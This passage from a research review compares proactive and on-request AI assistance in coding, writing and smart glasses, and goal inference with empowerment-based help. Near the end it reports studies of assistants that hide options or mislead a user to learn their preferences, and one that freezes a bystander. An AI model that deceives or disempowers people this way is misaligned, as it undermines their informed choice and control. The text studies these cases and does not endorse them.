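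A person in a kitchen can have far more than six goals, and these change as they work. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose new goals during the task. Once the person has opened the oven, it might add "put food in the oven" to the list. The robot then uses the person's joystick movements to update the probability of each goal, and it hands back full control if the movements fit none of them. In a study with 12 people, participants spent less time steering and were more satisfied than with other recent methods. The language model also writes the programs that move the arm, but these were imprecise, so people still had to correct small mistakes by hand. Other researchers avoid listing goals by training the robot to increase the person's empowerment.

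## Unprompted and requested help in programming and office work

A robot arm can infer what its user wants from the joystick movements the user is already making. Assistants for programmers and writers have weaker evidence, because typing, scrolling and pauses rarely show whether a person wants help. Some tools therefore offer only user-invoked help, waiting for a request. Others offer proactive help, using the person's behaviour to guess when an offer would be welcome.

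A proactive tool has to infer both what the person needs and whether they want help now. A person who makes a request wants help now, but the request may still be unclear, so a user-invoked tool may infer goals too. The controlled studies of programming mostly vary whether the user or the tool starts the exchange and use the same language model in every version of the tool.

### One assistant in three versions

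Pu and colleagues built a programming assistant called Codellaborator on GPT-4 and tested three versions of it. One responded only when the user sent a message or wrote a comment in the code. Another also stepped in unasked, by sending messages or editing the code. The full version did the same but also displayed its own cursor and a small bubble with text such as "Thinking...". Users could also attach a conversation to a particular line of code.

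Eighteen computer science students used all three versions, in a balanced order, to write three small Python programs: an event scheduler, a word-guessing game and a budget tracker. Each program had to pass a set of tests within 30 minutes. The students finished 50 of the 54 programs, taking about 17 minutes on average, and completion time did not differ significantly between versions. The researchers logged 1,004 exchanges. In the table, the interpretation times are averages from the 857 exchanges in which both sides took part, and the other figures are average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

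| | Waits for requests | Proactive | Proactive, with visible presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to interpret a response | 34.5 s | 19.8 s | 18.7 s |
| Sense of disruption | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Awareness of what the AI was doing | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |
| Felt like a tool, not a partner | 5.67 | 4.17 | 3.61 |

The difference of about 15 seconds in interpretation time doesn't prove that the same answer is easier to understand when the assistant offers it unprompted. The averages leave out the offers that users ignored. When users had to ask for help, they may also have saved their requests for harder problems, whose answers take longer to read.

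Participants found both proactive versions significantly more disruptive than the one that waited. The visible presence may have made interruptions easier to bear, but the difference between 4.61 and 3.78 was not statistically significant. Some participants found the extra cursor itself distracting.

The assistant stepped in unasked 398 times, or roughly once every minute and a half. Users took up 53% of these interventions and ignored 35%, and the other 12% disrupted their work. By a rough calculation, those disruptions could cancel the time saved. If each of the 212 interventions that users took up saved 15 seconds, and each of the 138 they ignored took two seconds to glance at, the net saving would be about 2,900 seconds. That saving would disappear if each of the 48 disruptions wasted a minute. Programmers who lose their train of thought can easily take that long to recover it.

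With proactive help, half the participants came to rely on the assistant to write the code and acted more as reviewers. Some liked this, but others felt less in control or worried that they no longer understood their own program. One said that their sense of ownership fell as the assistant became more proactive. Poor understanding could make the code slower to change later, but the study ended when the tests passed, so it didn't measure this.

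### What a pause means

Codellaborator could step in when the user stopped all activity for 30 seconds, kept a piece of code selected for 15 seconds, wrote a comment, finished a block of code, ran the program or pasted in several lines. After each of these six signals, GPT-4 analyzed the code to determine whether to act. If the user ignored an offer made after a pause or a selection, the assistant waited longer before making another.

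When an offer followed a clear step in the work, users usually took it up. They accepted 73% of offers after pasted code and 67% after a program run. But they ignored about half of the offers made when they finished a block of code, the most common trigger. Many of those messages only acknowledged the new code and asked whether the user needed anything else.

Users took up 69% of the offers that followed a comment, but comments also led to misunderstandings. The assistant could treat a comment as a request for code, as GitHub Copilot does, but some people write comments only as what one participant called "helpful little notes for myself". These misunderstandings occasionally disrupted users even in the version that was supposed to wait. Selecting code was also ambiguous, because some participants did it out of habit to focus their attention on a passage.

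Pu and colleagues misjudged pauses more than any other signal. Participants said that when they paused, they were usually thinking hard about the design or a problem, and that they preferred to ask for help themselves once they had failed to solve it. The researchers had expected an idle user to have attention to spare or to be stuck.

Bayes' rule shows why a pause is such weak evidence. Suppose a programmer is stuck 10% of the time, and that a long pause occurs in 60% of stuck moments but only 20% of the others. After a pause, the probability that the programmer is stuck is

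$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 0.25.$$

Programmers pause three times as often when they are stuck, but three out of four offers of help made during pauses would still interrupt someone who is making progress. An error message after a program run is better evidence, because it shows that there is something to fix.

Exchanges were also about three times as likely to be disruptive when participants were writing new code as when they were debugging (4.7% compared with 1.5%, calculated from the published shares). Participants disagreed about unrequested feedback after an error. Three welcomed it, while two opposed it because they feared it would introduce more errors.

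### More tests passed, with a weaker baseline

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a clearer gain in productivity. In their experiment, 65 students each spent 20 minutes programming with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions, in random order. All the assistants used GPT-4o. The tasks included adding features to an online shop and working with an unfamiliar software package.

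The basic proactive version displayed up to three suggestions at a time, each as a one-line summary that the user could expand. It waited until the user had been idle for 5 seconds and left at least 20 seconds between offers, though it responded immediately if the program produced an error. Another version could also preview a suggestion as a change to the user's code. The persistent version had no preview, waited only 5 seconds between offers and showed five suggestions at a time.

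| Proactive version | Increase in tests passed over ordinary chat | Participants who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18.0% ± 5.8 | 90% |
| With preview | 12.1% ± 5.1 | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% ± 5.0 | 47% |

All three increases were statistically significant, but they are too similar to show which version helped most. Participants' preferences differed much more between versions. The persistent version helped people pass more tests, yet fewer than half wanted it, and participants called it distracting and annoying. They opened more of its suggestions than users of the basic version (9.5 per task compared with 6.4) but copied fewer into their code (2.1 compared with 3.1), though neither difference was significant. Chen and colleagues had removed some guidance from this version's prompts, so worse suggestions may have contributed to the annoyance.

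The main weakness is that the baseline, an ordinary chat assistant, couldn't see the user's code, while the proactive versions could. Users of the ordinary chat had to copy in the relevant code and describe the problem, and one participant called it "pretty useless" because it lacked context. The gain therefore combines the benefits of seeing the code and offering help unasked. In the Codellaborator study, the three versions did not differ significantly in completion time or in how aware of the user's actions participants rated them. That study was small enough to miss a modest gain, but the contrast suggests that access to the code may account for much of the improvement that Chen and colleagues measured.

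A version that could see the code but made suggestions only when participants pressed a button would have separated the two effects. The proactive versions already had a button for requesting suggestions. Participants pressed it an average of 1.7 times with the basic version and 2.9 times with the preview version, so they still wanted to ask for help even when the assistant also offered it unprompted.

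Proactive help can raise problems the user hasn't noticed, an advantage that a button can't fully replace. Participants said the assistant suggested things they "didn't know to ask for". Among the 69 suggestions they formally accepted, the most common types were ideas for new features and fixes for hidden bugs, with 18 each, and only one explained existing code. In the shop-style tasks, 33% of the programs written with proactive help included the user's own tests, compared with 13% with ordinary chat. The instructions had asked for tests, so the assistant may have helped partly by reminding users to write them.

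### Five days in a working editor

Students working on set tasks for 20 or 30 minutes may react differently from professionals at work. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied developers using an editor from the software company JetBrains for their own projects, in 12 programming languages. For at least five working days in May and June 2025, the editor offered to improve their code after they gave the AI an unclear request, declined an edit it had proposed, or committed their changes (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history). Fifteen developers completed the study, and the logs recorded 229 offers.

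Developers opened 52% of the 155 offers that followed a commit and 46% of the 35 that followed an unclear request. After a declined edit, they opened only 31% of the 39 offers and dismissed 62%. One developer said these offers felt "like advertisement".

Laboratory and field studies both found that people are more open to help when they have just finished something. A developer in the pilot study explained that they write code first and improve it later, so they welcome a review only once the code feels ready. Finishing a small step may not be enough, since the students ignored half of the offers that followed a finished block.

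The results for moments of difficulty are less consistent. Students seldom found help disruptive while they were debugging, but the professionals mostly rejected help offered after they had turned down an edit. A failed program run shows that something is wrong, whereas someone who declines an edit may have a better idea.

Engagement stayed steady over the five days, which Kuo and colleagues take as a sign that the offers were more than a novelty. But the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8 over that time, so engagement may have looked steady because people who disliked the offers stopped using the editor.

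The study also appears to confirm that people interpret unrequested help faster. Developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to a suggestion in chats that the assistant had started and 101 seconds in chats that they had started themselves. There are several reasons for caution about this comparison:

- It covers only 33 proactive and 50 requested sessions, all of which ended with the developer accepting or copying the suggestion. Suggestions that people read and rejected don't count.
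- The paper attributes the sessions to 18 participants, though only 15 developers completed the study. The larger number comes from anonymous logs of 18 machines, which include people who dropped out.
- The statistical test was designed for matched pairs, but the researchers drew 33 of the 50 requested sessions at random to make the groups equal. They do not report matching sessions by developer.
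- Nobody assigned developers at random to ask or to wait. They may have asked about harder problems, and the answers took a different form. Examples that the developer had to adapt made up 42% of the requested suggestions but only 15% of the proactive ones, which were mostly ready-made changes.

The direction matches the laboratory result, but the field study can't show that 56 seconds of reading time disappeared because the assistant spoke first.

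About two-thirds of the developers said that the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27% found them reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. To protect privacy, the researchers did not collect any code, so they could not check whether it improved. The feature scored an above-average 72.8 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026) points out that researchers have validated this scale only for systems that wait for the user, so it may miss problems such as bad timing.

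### What newer models may change

The two laboratory studies used models that are now old. Codellaborator ran on a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and *Need Help?* used GPT-4o, from 2024. Current models write much better code, so the numbers of tests passed and the complaints about irrelevant suggestions are best read as describing assistants of that time. A student today could probably get any of these small programs from a single request, so a proactive assistant would save little work.

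The findings about timing may last longer, because they depend on how people work as well as on the model. A more capable model might judge from the surrounding code whether a programmer is stuck, but it still can't see what someone is thinking during a pause. None of these studies tested the same signals with successive models, so nobody has measured how much the problem shrinks as models improve.

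*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) also describes how agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Devin have become part of developers' daily work. It distinguishes between agents that respond to a prompt and then stop, and agents that watch continuously, decide whether to speak, and learn from the developer's reactions. Codellaborator learned from reactions in a simple way when it lengthened its waiting time after an ignored offer. People who delegate whole tasks type less code themselves, so an assistant has fewer pauses and finished blocks to go by and may need other signals.

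### Help that writers can ignore

*AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison of the two kinds of help with writing. The system tracks how someone writes a short story, including typing speed, deletions and cursor movements, and uses a language model to infer what the person is doing, such as looking for ideas or revising. After a short pause in typing, it chooses up to three of 14 kinds of help and shows a discreet notification.

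Eleven people tried both this system and ordinary prompting. The results gave early evidence that inferred help made it easier to explore and express ideas, but participants also raised concerns about timing and control. In a second study, with ten people, both versions were proactive, but only one used the writer's behaviour as well as the text to choose the help. Writers engaged substantially more with that version's suggestions. Yoshida and colleagues tested which help to offer and kept the simple rule about pauses, so their results provide little evidence about when to offer it.

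In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) let users decide when an assistant should offer help. For a week, 16 employees of a large software company did their own writing with assistants they had designed. They chose each assistant's role, such as finding evidence or challenging an argument, and the signals that could prompt it to offer help. They also wrote a description of when its help would be relevant. After a signal, a language model checked the text against that description before offering help.

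The system made 1,100 offers in 66 sessions, or about one for every minute of writing. The table shows what writers did with them.

| Signal | Offers | Ignored | Read the suggestion only | Had the AI write or edit text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in typing | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| End of a sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Text selected | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |

Pauses were again the weakest signal, even though a language model had assessed the context first. Participants said a pause could mean they were stuck or concentrating. Selecting text worked much better here than in Codellaborator. These writers had set up the signals themselves, so they knew that keeping a passage selected could bring help, which makes the selection close to a request.

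Writers ignored 58% of the offers overall, yet they rated the help 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 7.9 for timeliness. An offer appeared as a small tag beside the text and faded after 15 seconds if the writer did nothing, so ignoring it took almost no effort. The share of offers ignored is therefore a poor measure of annoyance unless researchers consider how the offers appear. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a version that waited for requests, so we can't tell from the ratings whether writers would have done as well with a chatbot. Some writers said that chatbots were hard to use when they didn't know what to ask.

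*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recommends that writing tools wait to be asked, because unrequested suggestions can break concentration and make writers feel managed. In its evaluation, though, writers still felt less ownership of the text than when they wrote without AI, even though suggestions entered the draft only when they asked. The paper also acknowledges that people may forget that help is available, and that proactive help may suit people who need accessibility support or who write a lot of standard text.

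### Which emails people want help with

If an assistant can't rely on pauses, it might look at the task instead. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people who handle email at work pairs of imaginary emails and asked them to choose the one they would rather have AI draft a reply to. The emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to answer them, the sender's importance, and whether they were routine.

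Across 750 choices, people tended to want help with emails that took effort to answer (a correlation of 0.60), while urgency made no difference overall. But when asked afterwards what had mattered, they ranked urgency highest. An email program that asked its users when to offer help might therefore interrupt them over urgent messages that need only a one-word reply.

The practical difference is smaller than the reversal suggests. A rule based on what people said mattered predicted 57.7% of their choices, one based on their actual choices predicted 61.3%, and one that weighted all four features equally predicted 58.9%. People also ranked urgency only slightly above effort, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. The four features leave most of the variation in choices unexplained. A preference between two imaginary emails doesn't show whether someone would welcome an offer of help while busy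 with something else.

Evidence on other office work is thinner. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), 14 people explored a data dashboard with what they believed was an AI assistant, but a researcher was watching their screens, listening to them think aloud and deciding when to send a message. The study aimed to learn what people expect from such an assistant, so it did not measure whether the messages helped. *ProAgentBench* (2026) uses real-world data to test language models on proactive help and leaves studies with live users to future work.

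### Assistance through smart glasses

A proactive assistant used away from a desk has to work out from a person's surroundings what they need. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for smart glasses that might show the next bus when the wearer approaches a stop, or compare prices when they look at a product. The system tracks movement and location continuously. It normally takes a picture once a minute, but every five seconds when the wearer is moving or near somewhere like a shop or station. A vision-language model then decides whether the wearer needs help and which of 20 tools, such as a transit timetable, to use.

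In a test of ProAgent, 20 people recorded 92 hours of their daily lives with glasses or a chest camera. They later watched the recordings and marked when they would have accepted help, and what kind. These periods lasted 2.8 minutes on average, so a delay of a few seconds would seldom matter. ProAgent identified when to help up to 27.7% more accurately than other proactive systems and made up to 20.5% fewer false detections, which are offers of help that nobody wanted.

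The remaining errors show that the right moment to help depends on the person. ProAgent compared prices for someone who wanted this only for expensive goods, and showed bus times to someone who was just walking past the stop. When it learned from wearers' spoken feedback, false detections fell by 5.8%. A filter also blocked repeated offers and checked whether the wearer was paying attention to the relevant object. Without the filter, the number of reminders nearly doubled but the $F_1$ score, which combines precision and recall, hardly changed, so a similar score can hide a large difference in how often a system interrupts people.

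The same 20 people then rated the help that ProAgent generated from the recordings. Of these, 85% were satisfied and said they would use it in daily life, and 75% found it useful. They preferred concrete information, such as an arrival time, to being asked whether they needed help, much as the programming students had ignored messages that only offered more assistance. But 90% of the raters had never used a proactive assistant, and the study didn't compare ProAgent with simply asking a phone for the same information.

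Rating an assistant's help afterwards is also a more lenient test than using the assistant. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) criticises earlier work on proactive language-model assistants for relying on passive users, because people change what they do in response to an assistant. If it adds soap to a shopping list, the user no longer has to, and if it adds the wrong thing, the user has to notice and remove it. Recordings made without the assistant can't capture either reaction. The paper proposes a simulated phone user who responds to the assistant as it acts, but it is again unclear how closely the simulated user resembles a real one.

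## How goal inference fails, and helping without it

Smart glasses that show bus times to someone only walking past the stop have inferred a goal the person doesn't have. Goal-inferring assistants have also failed in other ways.

| Cause of the failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The true goal is missing from the assistant's list | A robot puts a block on the square the person is trying to reach |
| The assistant commits too early | The household helper in *MindZero* saved people less time when it named only the likeliest goal |
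| Its model of the person is wrong | CLIPS helped with the wrong gem after the person took a poor route |
| It reads meaning into accidental signals | Codellaborator took programmers' notes to themselves as requests for code |
| It treats its own past behaviour as evidence | A robot that has not moved concludes that the person doesn't need help |

Watching for longer can help an assistant that commits too early, but not one whose list of possible goals leaves out the true one. Suppose the list contains goals A and B, and the person wants C. Each move the person makes would have a probability of 30% if they wanted A, 10% if they wanted B and 90% if they wanted C. After two moves, an assistant that began by treating A and B as equally likely gives A a probability of 90%, even though the moves are nine times as likely under C as under A. The probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 100%,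 so they can't show that every goal on the list is wrong. An assistant has to check for that separately, as the joystick system built by Fu and colleagues does.

A wrong model of the person is harder to detect, and the clones of Overcooked players show that an accurate model is hard to build.

### A robot that learns from standing still

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain how an assistant can mistake its own behaviour for evidence about the person. The joint plan $\pi_g$ that CLIPS attributes to someone with goal $g$ covers the robot's moves as well as the person's, so it is tempting to compare both players' moves with the plan:

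$$P(g \mid \text{moves}) \propto P(g)\prod_t P(a^H_t, a^R_t \mid s_t, \pi_g).$$

Here $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the person's and the robot's moves at step $t$, and $s_t$ is the state of the board. This formula suits an outsider watching two partners, but it can mislead a robot that is one of them.

Suppose gem A is behind a locked door, and the best plan is for the robot to fetch the key. Gem B is out in the open, so the robot has nothing to do. The person takes three steps that fit both gems equally well. The robot stands still during those steps because it is waiting to find out what the person wants. If standing still has a probability of 20% per step under the plan for A and 80% under the plan for B, and the gems started out equally likely, the formula gives

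$$P(B) = \frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} \approx 0.98.$$

The robot is now almost certain that the person doesn't need help, so it stays where it is. Its belief in B rises further, even though the person has done nothing to suggest B.

The mistake is that the 20% and 80% describe what the person's plan expects of the robot. The robot actually stood still because of its own rule for choosing actions, and it didn't know the plan. CLIPS therefore leaves the robot's moves out of the evidence:

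$$P(g \mid \text{moves}) \propto P(g)\prod_t P(a^H_t \mid s_t, \pi_g).$$

In the example, the belief in B stays at 50%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this as treating the robot's moves as interventions, which change the world but are not evidence of the person's plan. The robot can still learn from how the person reacts. If the person stops waiting and goes to fetch the key, that is evidence for gem A.

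Earlier work on cooperation used the first formula even for partners taking part in the task. None of the baselines in the CLIPS experiments made this error, so the experiments don't show how much harm it causes in practice.

### Clearing the way

An assistant that doesn't infer goals avoids most of these mistakes. It could instead try to increase the person's empowerment, or influence over what happens next, which researchers usually define as

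$$E(s) = \max_{p(A)} \big[H(S') - H(S' \mid A)\big],$$

where $A$ is a sequence of the person's actions from state $s$, and $S'$ is the state it leads to. $H(S')$ is the uncertainty about the outcome, measured in bits, and $H(S' \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions.

In a world without chance events, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. Someone trapped by heavy blocks can reach only one square, so their empowerment is 0 bits. If the assistant moves a block so that the person can reach eight squares, their empowerment rises to 3 bits.

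*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a goal-inferring robot guesses B and opens it. A robot that increases empowerment opens both B and C. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

The experiment used a small gridworld where blocks trapped a simulated person, either in a corner or in the centre. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. Each version had 100 trials, and the step counts leave out trials in which the person never reached the goal.

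| Assistant | Success, corner | Steps, corner | Success, centre | Steps, centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers goal from two options, including the true one | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers goal from two options, true one missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers goal, every square an option | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |

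Goal inference worked better when the list was short and correct. People reached the goal in the centre in about half as many steps as with the empowerment assistant. When the list was long or incorrect, the goal-inferring assistant sometimes put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, giving no further clues, until the trial ended after 1,000 steps.

A real person would probably step back, point or complain. The simulated person was more patient, which makes goal inference look worse. The list of possible goals also included the true one when every square was an option. An assistant that considered how bad it would be to cover each possible goal, as CLIPS considers how bad it would be to open the wrong door, might have avoided many of these failures. Du and colleagues suggest combining the methods, since an assistant that switched to increasing empowerment would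 move the block away again.

### Landing a spacecraft

The user study used *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override the player's controls. It could not see the flags, but it remembered the player's last 20 inputs. Du and colleagues trained two copilots to land at the right site and gave one of them an extra reward for the player's empowerment.

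Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so they simulated ten random flights from each state and measured how widely the final positions varied. Twenty people played 50 rounds with each copilot, in a balanced order, while the copilots continued to learn.

Players landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other one (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 compared with 5.55 out of 7). They felt more in control with it (4.7 compared with 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

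The empowerment copilot mainly helped by keeping the craft slow and steady. Players said this gave them less control over the sideways thrusters, but most were able to work with it. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing, because a hovering craft could still go almost anywhere and landing would end the flight.

Both copilots learned from a reward for landing at the correct site, so the study shows that adding empowerment to that reward helped, not that empowerment can replace the goal. The copilot without empowerment could learn to infer the site from the player's inputs but kept no explicit list of possible sites, so the study also didn't compare empowerment with a method like CLIPS.

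### Larger grids and kitchens

Random simulations become less useful as the number of possible futures grows. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained neural networks to estimate a related quantity, effective empowerment:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\right].$$

$I$ measures how much the person's current move reveals about a later state $s^+$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This measure is based only on how the person actually behaves, whereas the original covers everything the person could do. Suppose a pot of soup ends up full half the time overall, but 80% of the time after the person adds an onion. If the person adds an onion and the pot fills up, the assistant's reward is $\log_2(0.8/0.5)$, or about 0.68 bits. The assistant learns to act so that the person's moves have more effect.

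In the gridworld with two blocks, this method eventually did about as well as Du and colleagues' method, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, it earned much more reward than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then tested their method in three Overcooked kitchens, where a behaviour clone took the human's role.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random moves |
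|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one game, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. Filling the other pot might have produced soup sooner, but following its partner made the partner's choice matter more.

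The new method scored highest in every kitchen, but its comparison with reward inference is weak evidence against inferring goals. The reward inference baseline barely beat random moves in one kitchen and did much worse in another, so it was probably a poor example of goal inference. Myers and colleagues also point out that they didn't test the method with real people.

### Completing only the obvious part

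Ellis and colleagues adapted the idea to programming tools. A programmer who types predictable code has little influence at that moment, because almost anyone would type the same thing. If the assistant writes the predictable part and stops, the programmer gets to a decision that matters sooner.

To build the training examples, they took existing programs, cut each one off at a random point, and had a language model estimate how predictable the rest was. They trained the assistant on the longest continuation of $i$ tokens that satisfied

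$$-\log_2 P(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{code so far}) < \eta.$$

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 95%, 95%, 90% and 40%. The first three together have a probability of 81%, and adding the fourth reduces it to 32%. With $\eta = 0.32$, which Ellis and colleagues used with simulated programmers, the minimum is about 80%, so the continuation stops after three tokens. In a pilot study, people tended to prefer $\eta = 4$, which allows continuations with a probability as low as 6%.

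Eighteen people then tried the assistant with $\eta = 4$ and an untrained version of the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Each person worked on one Python problem, first alone for 25 minutes and then with each assistant, in random order, for 15 minutes. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
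| Participants who would prefer to use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference corresponds to 14 of the 18 people. The published p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give 0.031, so the result is significant at the 0.05 level either way. Participants also chose the trained assistant's suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, but that could easily be chance.

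People probably liked having less to read. The trained assistant showed each person about 9,000 characters of suggestions (the number of suggestions multiplied by their length), compared with 27,000 for the other assistant. People accepted a higher share of the trained assistant's suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 compared with 21. They may have deleted fewer characters partly because the suggestions were shorter.

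The study measured preferences and editing, and did not report whether people solved more problems. It also compared the trained assistant with an ordinary autocomplete tool, so it is better evidence for stopping at the next decision than for giving up goal inference. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, and Ellis and colleagues note that everyday code can be very different.

### Hiding options from the person

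An assistant that knows exactly what someone wants may serve them best by offering them fewer options. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistance games in which neither player sees everything. It defines interference as choosing an action that gives the person less information than another action with otherwise identical effects. Even an assistant that completely shares the person's goal can have three reasons to interfere.

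The first is to pass on what it knows. Suppose someone asks for a list of the available versions of a software package, and only some work with the person's other software. The assistant knows which ones work but can't send a message. Its best move is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, so whichever version the person picks will work.

The assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. In another example, someone chooses between two computers that both have ordinary processors. The assistant will have to choose for them later, so it has a reason to find out whether they prefer machines built for graphics processors. It can mislead them by making one of the two look like a graphics machine, then see which one they pick.

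Finally, less information can make a decision easier. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A manual gives the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better setting, so its readers expect that setting to be worth 4. If people choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected value, they average 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The summary makes a mistake less likely when the better setting is worth only 1, and this outweighs the slightly higher risk when it is worth 7.

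In theory, free communication in both directions removes the first two reasons, but Emmons and colleagues warn that real messages take time and that people may misunderstand them. The third reason can remain even when both sides know the same things.

In their experiment, a simulated person chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second number for some of them. The assistant can hide products but can't say anything about them. The rules imply the following average scores if the assistant sees the second number for two products and hides the ones it expects to be worst.

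| Products hidden | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person picks at random | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Person always picks the best number they see | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.21 |

Someone who picks at random does best when the assistant hides four products, which makes the choice for them. A careful person gains slightly if the assistant hides one, but loses if it hides three or four, because the choice then makes too little use of their own information. Emmons and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations with 30,000 trials per setting. When the assistant had no information of its own, hiding products only lowered the score, and the more information it had, the more reason there was to hide them.

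No real people took part, and the score doesn't measure whether someone would object to an assistant that secretly narrowed their choices. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could tell users when they withhold something and let users override that decision.

### When more influence is the wrong aim

An assistant that maximised empowerment would have little reason to shorten the software list, even though the shorter list helps. People also give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant should not try to stop them. Similarly, if someone wanted to shut themselves in a quiet room, an assistant that maximised only empowerment would hold the door open, because closing it would cut the number of squares they can reach from, say, 16 to 4, and their empowerment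 from 4 bits to 2.

Myers and colleagues proved a link between the two aims. If $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment, $J$ is the person's average reward and $\beta$ is how consistently they choose good moves, then

$$J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}.$$

The proof applies to a person who looks far ahead, can eventually reach every state, and is equally likely to want any of them. Real goals are seldom spread so evenly. The result is also an average over many possible goals, so a particular person can still be worse off. It guarantees only a minimum reward. With $\beta = e$, raising $\mathcal{E}$ from 0.04 to 0.09 raises that minimum from 0.2 to 0.3, but a person who was already earning 0.5 could drop to 0.3.

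The estimate of empowerment can be wrong too. Du and colleagues estimated it from the spread (variance) of final positions, which can rank situations in the wrong order. Someone who can reach only two points, 4 metres to the left or right, has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 16. Someone who can reach any of the nine whole-metre points from 4 metres left to 4 metres right has 3.2 bits but a variance of only 6.7. Gusts of wind would also increase the variance without giving the person any more control.

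Ellis and colleagues' method relies on predictability, which is an imperfect guide to what matters. A variable's name can be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does, while a predictable "less than" sign can be a serious bug if the programmer needed "less than or equal to".

Increasing one person's influence can also reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in small gridworlds with movable boxes. They tested two kinds of assistant in 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

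| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two kinds of assistant differed significantly only in the last two rows, where the goal-inferring one harmed bystanders more often. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The empowerment assistant's calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to interfere.

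These figures show how often the bystander lost influence, but not how much. Some of the losses were also failures to help. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because moving it would not have helped the user.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that gave equal weight to both people's empowerment. They compared it with the user-only version in 106 layouts where that version had reduced the bystander's influence. The equal-weight assistant increased the bystander's influence in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward.
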